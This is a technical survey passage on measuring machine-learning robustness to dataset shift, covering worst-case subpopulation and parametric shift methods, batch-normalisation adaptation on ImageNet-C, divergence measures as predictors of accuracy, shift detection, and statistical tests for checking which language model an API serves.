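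In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) search for a worst case within a limited family of changes. They illustrate the method with a simulated disease that affects half of all patients. Doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model that uses both the test result and whether a test was ordered is right 75% of the time. It predicts that patients without a test are healthy.

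At a share of 20%, the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues finds a subpopulation in which every healthy patient has a test and no sick patient does, although no hospital would work this way. Such a subpopulation exists because 27% of healthy patients had tests and 27% of sick patients did not, which is enough of each to fill it. Even at a share of 40%, the worst case is a subpopulation in which 67% of healthy patients and only 33% of sick ones have tests, and the model's accuracy is about 42%.

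Thams and colleagues instead describe the change by a few numbers. If $p$ is the probability that a given patient has a test, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\delta_0+\delta_1Y,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. So $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a change for sick patients only. The regulator sets limits on both, looks at the worst case, and tightens the limits if it is unrealistic.

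| Limits | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All healthy patients tested, no sick ones | 16% |
| $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| $\delta_1=0$, $\delta_0$ between −1.05 and 1.05 | 11% of healthy and 49% of sick patients tested | 69% |

The last row corresponds to a fall in the overall testing rate from 50% to 30%. The model is the same in every row, so the difference between 16% and 69% comes entirely from judgements about which shifts are plausible. A model that passes on an implausibly large set of shifts also passes on the plausible ones, because the set includes them. If it fails, the regulator has to examine the worst case before deciding whether the failure matters.

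For fixed $\delta$, the loss is again a reweighted average. In the last row, for example, a tested sick patient has a weight of $0.49/0.73=0.67$. But searching for the worst $\delta$ is difficult, and the weights can become very uneven. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original distribution by

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

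where $g$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the loss at $\delta=0$. Both are computable from covariances in the original data. If only $\delta_0$ can change, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same $Z$. A positive value means that the model does worse on tested patients than on otherwise similar untested ones, so more testing would initially raise the loss.

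The comparison of the two searches used a network that classifies the gender of computer-generated faces. The shifts changed the frequencies of attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick through 31 parameters, and the length of $\delta$ was at most 2. A generator produced new images for each shift, so the network's true accuracy under that shift was known.

| Search | True accuracy at the worst shift found | Estimated accuracy there | Time |
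|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 88.9% | 82.1% | 2.14 s |
| Quadratic approximation | 87.4% | 86.3% | 0.01 s |

The original accuracy was 91.2%. The figures are averages over 100 simulations. Searching by reweighting found a less harmful shift and greatly overestimated its effect, probably because it favoured shifts whose estimated loss was high by chance. The quadratic approximation found the more harmful of the two shifts in 96% of simulations. But it becomes less accurate as shifts grow, and reweighting can be the better choice for large changes in a binary variable.

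The parametric method also needs the relevant variables to be in the data. It can make bald women more common but can't change what a face with given attributes looks like. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen family omits an important real change, a good result may create false confidence.

### Events missing from the evaluation data

Both methods reweight existing records, so, like reweighting in adaptation, they cannot assess an event that never occurred in the data. In the five-group example, every older patient had at least one test, so the estimated worst-case risk would be the same whether the model's loss on untested older patients was 0.1 or 0.9. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the same point about intensive care, where some events occur that cannot occur in an emergency department.

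Rare events are only slightly easier to assess. If ten of 10,000 patients belong to a type that the model usually misdiagnoses, a regression that smooths its predictions may predict about the same loss for them as for similar patients. The method then leaves them out of the worst subpopulation, and the debiasing step does not add their losses back. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the estimated risk too low when the subpopulation is a small share of patients.

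### Moving the inputs

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) presents a method that creates new inputs rather than reweighting existing ones. The user chooses a new average for some feature, and the method finds the distribution closest to the data that has that average. It measures closeness by Wasserstein-2 distance, which squares how far each point moves. Squaring penalizes large moves heavily, so the smallest change that raises the average age by five years is to add five years to everyone's age and leave their other features alone.

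This method stress-tests a model under a shift the user chooses, and uses the distance only to keep other changes small. Robust training with Wasserstein balls instead searches the ball for the distribution with the highest loss. Because this method does no such search, a model that passes may still fail under another shift of the same size.

The moved inputs also have no true labels. A patient who had no sepsis at 60 might have had it at 65. Monteiro and Loubes therefore report how the predictions change instead of how accurate they are. They used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and moved the average of one feature as far as its 5th or 95th percentile. Changing age or education altered nearly 10% of the predictions. This measures sensitivity, not error, since older or better-educated people may be more likely to have high incomes.

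A network that classified small greyscale pictures of clothes with 91% accuracy changed almost 20% of its predictions when the pictures were made brighter, but few when they were made darker. Brightening a picture doesn't change which item of clothing it shows, so the original labels remain valid. The network's accuracy on the brighter pictures must therefore be at least about 71%, and researchers could measure it directly, as they do with deliberately corrupted images.

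Monteiro and Loubes argue that keeping the Wasserstein distance small makes the new data realistic. That is plausible for small changes, but adding 20 years to every age would turn a 90-year-old into a 110-year-old with the same job and working hours. Subpopulation methods include only real patients in the worst case, but may combine them in very unrealistic proportions.

### Scoring quality and stability separately

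Measuring how far a model's performance falls is not enough to assess it, because a model can be stable without being useful. A model that never diagnoses sepsis would have exactly 97.9% accuracy in every subpopulation at Hospital A, since the share of patients with sepsis is the same in each.

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) give two scores to each of their models, which predict the paths of road users for self-driving cars. Like the medical methods, theirs creates shifts from existing data, in this case about 45,000 driving scenes. One function describes each scene by some property, and another withholds the scenes at one extreme for testing. They used three properties: the number of irrelevant road users nearby, how much the scene matters for safety, and road layout. However, they retrained every model for each shift, so the scores describe a type of model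 and its training, not one fixed network.

For each measure of error $e$, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e_{\text{reference}}^{\text{seen}}}{e_{\text{model}}^{\text{seen}}}\times\frac{e_{\text{reference}}^{\text{unseen}}}{e_{\text{model}}^{\text{unseen}}}},$$

where "seen" scenes resemble the training data and "unseen" ones are the withheld extreme. For quality, the reference is a naive model that knows only the car's own past path. For stability, it is the same type of model trained and tested on a random split. A score above 1 means a lower error than the reference.

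With unfamiliar road layouts, for example, a model called Wayformer missed the true end point of a path by 2.72 metres on seen scenes and 2.93 on unseen ones. The naive model missed by 8.04 and 7.68 metres, so Wayformer's quality score on this measure is 2.78. With a random split, Wayformer's own errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, so its stability score is 0.82. Averaging over five measures of error and the three shifts gives:

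| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. AutoBot has the lowest stability score, but its predicted paths led to fewer collisions on the safety-relevant scenes than those of any other model. Its collision rate rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%, while Wayformer's rose by 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%. A buyer who compared only these relative increases would choose Wayformer, even though it had twice as many collisions.

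The stability score also depends on how difficult the scenes are. The naive model scored 1.19 on unfamiliar road layouts, probably because the withheld roads were mostly straight, which makes paths easier to predict. Small differences between models may not be meaningful, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per shift. In the tumour-slide experiments, random seeds alone had a large effect on accuracy at new hospitals.

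## What a measured distance says about accuracy

A hospital with a new scanner can quickly compute the distance between its old and new images, but it needs labels to measure how much less accurate its model is on the new ones. In experiments on photographs, text and questions about pictures, the distance predicts this loss of accuracy only roughly, and it works best for comparing shifts of the same kind. Better predictions would reduce the need for labels.

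Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet at five levels of severity. Researchers usually test a network on one image at a time, so it cannot adjust to the corruption. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue that this is often too strict, because a car in a sandstorm records many similarly damaged images in a row. So they first let the network adapt to unlabelled corrupted images.

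### Replacing the stored statistics

Their method adjusts batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. After training, a network normally uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored from the training data instead of computing them from the current batch.

Suppose a feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clear images, and fog halves its value. On foggy images its mean is 1 and its standard deviation 0.5. An image with value 3 in clear weather normalises to $(3-2)/1=1$. In fog the same image has value 1.5, which normalises to $(1.5-2)/1=-0.5$ with the stored statistics from clear images, so the next layer receives a below-average value instead of an above-average one. With statistics from foggy images, the result is $(1.5-1)/0.5=1$ again.

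The method makes this replacement in every normalisation layer without changing the network's weights. Like CORAL or an MMD penalty, it brings the features of the two domains closer, but it needs no further training.

Statistics from a few images are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\hat\mu_T,$$

and likewise for the variances. Here $n$ is the number of corrupted images, and $N$ sets the weight of the stored statistics, as though they came from $N$ images. The table gives the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50, which is its error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Without adaptation it is 76.7.

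| Corrupted images | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Adapting with one image helps if $N=16$, but with $N=1$ it makes the network far worse than no adaptation. Using more than about 32 images adds little. With all 50,000 images and no weight on the stored statistics, the score is 62.2, and ordinary accuracy rises from 39.2% to 50.7%.

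Schneider and colleagues also analyse the choice of $N$ for a single normally distributed feature. In their model, the expected squared error of the mixed mean is

$$\frac{N^2(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2+n\,\sigma_T^2}{(N+n)^2}.$$

This is smallest at $N=\sigma_T^2/(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2$, whatever the value of $n$. If the corruption moves the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best $N$ is 16, and it falls as the shift grows. The formula is only a rough guide, because it ignores the error in the variance and treats each image as a single reading of the feature.

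### Scores before and after adaptation

Adaptation also changes which network looks most robust. AugMix and DeepAugment are forms of data augmentation, ANT trains on noise chosen to cause mistakes, and Assemble Net combines several techniques. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet-50, and lower scores are better.

| Network | No adaptation | 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
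| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| Assemble Net | 52.3 | – | 50.1 |

ANT beats AugMix without adaptation but loses to it with adaptation. Adaptation also moves Assemble Net from first place to second. An ordinary network with no special training against corruption beats both ANT and AugMix if it has adapted and they have not.

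A robustness score is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the network saw the test distribution first. The first column shows results for one fixed network on 75 distributions. The last column shows results for a network adjusted separately to each distribution, using the same images it was tested on. The first column is relevant to a car that has just driven into a sandstorm, and the others are more relevant once the car has been there for a while.

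### Shifts that new statistics cannot correct

The method assumes that all the images have the same kind of damage. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It reduced the error from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and on unusual backgrounds. The error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks trained on ImageNet misclassify. Schneider and colleagues conclude that corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on, whereas on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A the main problem is which features it learned to use.

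The images also need a normal mix of classes, so Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test data. If every image in a batch shows a dog, normalisation subtracts part of what distinguishes dogs from everything else. This is another way that unequal class proportions cause harm.

Broad pre-training can make the correction unnecessary. With the correction, a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7 (lower is better). The same architecture pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. The large gains for ResNet-50 are therefore a poor predictor of the gains for a network with much more pre-training.

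### Predicting the error on a new corruption

The stored and new statistics also provide a distance. If each feature is normally distributed, its squared Wasserstein-2 distance, divided by the source variance, is

$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2+(\sigma_T-\sigma_S)^2}{\sigma_S^2}.$$

In the fog example this is $1+0.25=1.25$. Schneider and colleagues averaged the normalised distance over the network's layers and compared it with the error. Within a category of corruption, such as blur, the relation was close to a straight line. They then fitted a line to the five severity levels of one extra corruption per category, such as speckle noise, and used it to predict the errors for the others. These are the results for the unadapted ResNet-50:

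| Category | Error on the line at a distance of 1.5 | Mean predicted error | Mean true error | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 39% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 5.8 |
| Weather | 45% | 42.9% | 53.9% | 11.2 |
| Blur | 56% | 54.5% | 64.9% | 11.0 |
| Digital | 62% | 52.0% | 54.4% | 7.0 |

The same distance can correspond to an error of 39% or 62%, depending on the category. To use the method, a modeller would need to know the category and have labelled images with a similar corruption. Even then, the predictions underestimated the error on average in all four categories. The same was true for the adapted network, though its average misses were smaller, at 4.1 to 7.8 points.

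The distance still predicts error after adaptation, even though adaptation removes the differences in mean and variance that the distance measures. A likely explanation is that the distance also reflects how much information the corruption destroyed. Heavy blur, for example, changes a feature's statistics and also erases fine detail, which new statistics can't restore.

### Text and visual questions

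Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 measures on text in *Domain Divergences*. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on one dataset at a time and tested it on others, in 130 combinations of source and target. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names of people and places, and judging whether a review is positive. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the drop in performance.

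| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| JS divergence between word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, energy kernel | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CORAL | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

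No measure was best on all three tasks, and changing only the kernel could double or halve the correlation. Simple word counts did about as well as distances between the network's features. Even the best correlation for each task leaves much of the variation in the drop unexplained, since a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of it. Kashyap and colleagues also found that the datasets overlapped heavily, so a dataset may not be a single domain. They warn that differences in label distribution could affect the results.

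Correlations were stronger in a more recent test on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, on one dataset and tested it on nine others. Their main measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an example's features lie from the training mean, relative to the spread of the training data. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.63 for question features, −0.74 for picture features and −0.78 for both together.

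With about ten datasets, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.78 runs from roughly −0.3 to −0.95. Three of the datasets were far from the training data and also intrinsically hard, because their questions required reading text, coping with poor photographs or using outside knowledge. The correlation could partly reflect this difficulty rather than the shift.

Huang and colleagues also computed MMD on some of the datasets. The table compares it with the accuracy of the same fine-tuned model.

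| Test data | MMD × 10,000 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 20.10 | 86.3 |
| Irrelevant objects removed from pictures | 20.12 | 94.4 |
| Questions rephrased | 20.12 | 78.9 |
| Examples where common shortcuts fail | 20.20 | 71.7 |
| Questions about text in the picture | 22.44 | 42.1 |
| Users' own photographs | 23.02 | 22.9 |

The distance separates the two hardest datasets from the rest, but it is the same for the pictures with objects removed and the rephrased questions, although accuracy differs by 15.5 points. The starting value of about 20 is probably an artefact of counting self-pairs, in which an example is compared with itself. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, these pairs contribute $2/1000$, or 20 in the table's units. If the kernel is so narrow that it treats almost all other pairs as completely different, only the small remainder would carry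 information about the shift.

### Why distance and accuracy can disagree

Under covariate shift, a model's expected loss is the same function of the input in both domains, so the change in risk is the difference between that function's averages over the two domains. Wasserstein distance and MMD are each the largest such difference over a class of functions, and the function that attains it may be unrelated to the model's mistakes.

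Suppose a classifier uses an object's shape and ignores its colour. A camera that shifts the colour feature by 5 units creates a Wasserstein distance of 5 but no new errors. If every positive example is 0.01 above the decision boundary, a camera that lowers the shape feature by 0.02 creates a distance of only 0.02, but the classifier then gets every positive example wrong. A limit on the slope of the loss would prevent such a small shift from raising the loss this much, but the 0–1 loss has no such limit because it jumps at the boundary.

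Visual question answering may provide a real case of the second kind. In one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, an object that matters to the question is removed from the picture, which changes the correct answer. This dataset had the lowest Mahalanobis scores of all, yet accuracy was 69.4%, about 17 points lower than on the original data. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the dataset's small size or faults in it. Another possible reason is that erasing one of three zebras hardly changes a picture but changes the answer to "How many zebras are there?"

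Feature distances also depend on the scale of the features. Schneider and colleagues divided by the source variance because features with large values, such as those in the first layer, otherwise dominated the total. This removes the effect of scale, but it gives a feature that the classifier barely uses as much weight as one that determines its prediction. The Mahalanobis distance is also unaffected by rescaling, but its weakness is that it measures how far examples are from the training mean, so a test set of only very typical pictures would score lower than the training data.

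### Using the model's own outputs

A distance between two sets of images is the same for every model, so it cannot show which of two models will fail. For example, it could not have distinguished between the networks in *Accuracy on the Line* that did equally well at the source hospitals but very differently at the new one.

Agreement between models does depend on the models. If two classifiers give an image different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so

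$$R_T(h_1)+R_T(h_2)\;\ge\;\Pr_T\big[h_1(X)\ne h_2(X)\big].$$

If two networks disagree on 40% of the target images, their average error is at least 20%. This bound requires no labels or assumptions about the shift. In the tumour-slide example, a network with 95% accuracy at the new hospital and one with 50% must disagree on at least 45% of that hospital's images, so comparing them would have revealed a problem.

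The bound does not show that two networks that agree are accurate, because they may be making the same mistake. Networks with the same architecture and training data are likely to share many mistakes, so high agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than low agreement is of error. High agreement can still be useful, as it was when Xiong and colleagues chose among adapted medical networks.

A model's average confidence is another possible predictor of its accuracy on the target. The two are equal if the model's probabilities are well calibrated there. But a new scanner can make a model less accurate without making it less confident, and checking calibration requires target labels.

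### Detecting a shift and judging its harm

A less ambitious aim is to detect that the data have changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) applied ten kinds of shift to test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The shifts included noise, rotations, deliberate attacks and the removal of images of one class. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level, by number of test images.

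| What the test compares | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, one at a time | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted classes | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Accuracy of a domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Raw pixels, by MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| Features of an untrained network, by MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |

The best method overall used the classifier's own outputs. For each class, it applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions of the predicted probability for that class. With ten classes, it reports a shift only if at least one of the ten p-values is below 0.005, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that these separate tests did about as well as MMD, which compares all the dimensions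 together. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, partly because it uses half the data for training.

Detection depends on the sample size as well as the shift. The best method detected small rotations and similar changes 0% of the time with 10 images, 30% with 100 and 93% with 10,000. The damage to the classifier is the same at every sample size, so a smaller p-value does not mean a more harmful shift.

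Some shifts that the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the source showed objects from angles between 0° and 175° and the target showed them from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a harmless difference between MNIST's original training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. By contrast, moderate rotations, translations and zooms of MNIST digits were both detectable and harmful.

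To tell these cases apart, Rabanser and colleagues train a domain classifier, pick the images it most confidently assigns to the target, and have someone label them. If the model is often wrong on these images, they treat the shift as harmful. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the full sample. But the check can exaggerate the damage. If a fault ruins 10% of the images, the selected images may all be ruined ones. The model could then get every selected image wrong even though its overall accuracy fell by at most 10 points.

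### Checking which language model a service runs

The same kind of test can compare a language model's outputs instead of its inputs. A customer who pays for a model such as Llama through an online service usually cannot tell whether the provider has changed it, for example by quantising it (storing its weights with fewer digits) to save money. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) draw answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy, then estimate the MMD between the two sets. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word).

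The test therefore compares how often each token appears at each position, but not how often tokens appear together. Suppose the trusted copy outputs "red car" and "blue van" equally often, and the service outputs "red van" and "blue car" equally often. The average similarity is 1 within each set and 1 between them, so the MMD is $1+1-2=0$ although the answers never match. Some kernels can detect every difference, but they need more data. For instance, a kernel that counts only identical answers is useless if no answer occurs twice.

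With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 services that offered Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that the answers from 11 differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

Later work found that the MMD test has weaknesses. In the experiments of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its power to detect quantisation of smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms. Running the same model on different software could also produce a large MMD, so a positive result does not prove that the provider switched models. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, the Rank-based Uniformity Test of Zhu and colleagues (2025). For each prompt, this test takes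 one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them using the copy's token probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks is evidence of a change. The rank test requires access to the copy's probabilities, whereas the MMD test needs only text. Both tests check whether answers fit a distribution, unlike methods that give the service and the copy the same random seed and compare their outputs directly.

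The distance between two distributions only partly predicts the difference in accuracy. On programming problems, MMD explained 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between pairs of services or models. In one comparison, the MMD was large because one model wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense, but the accuracy gap was small because both were right less than 10% of the time.
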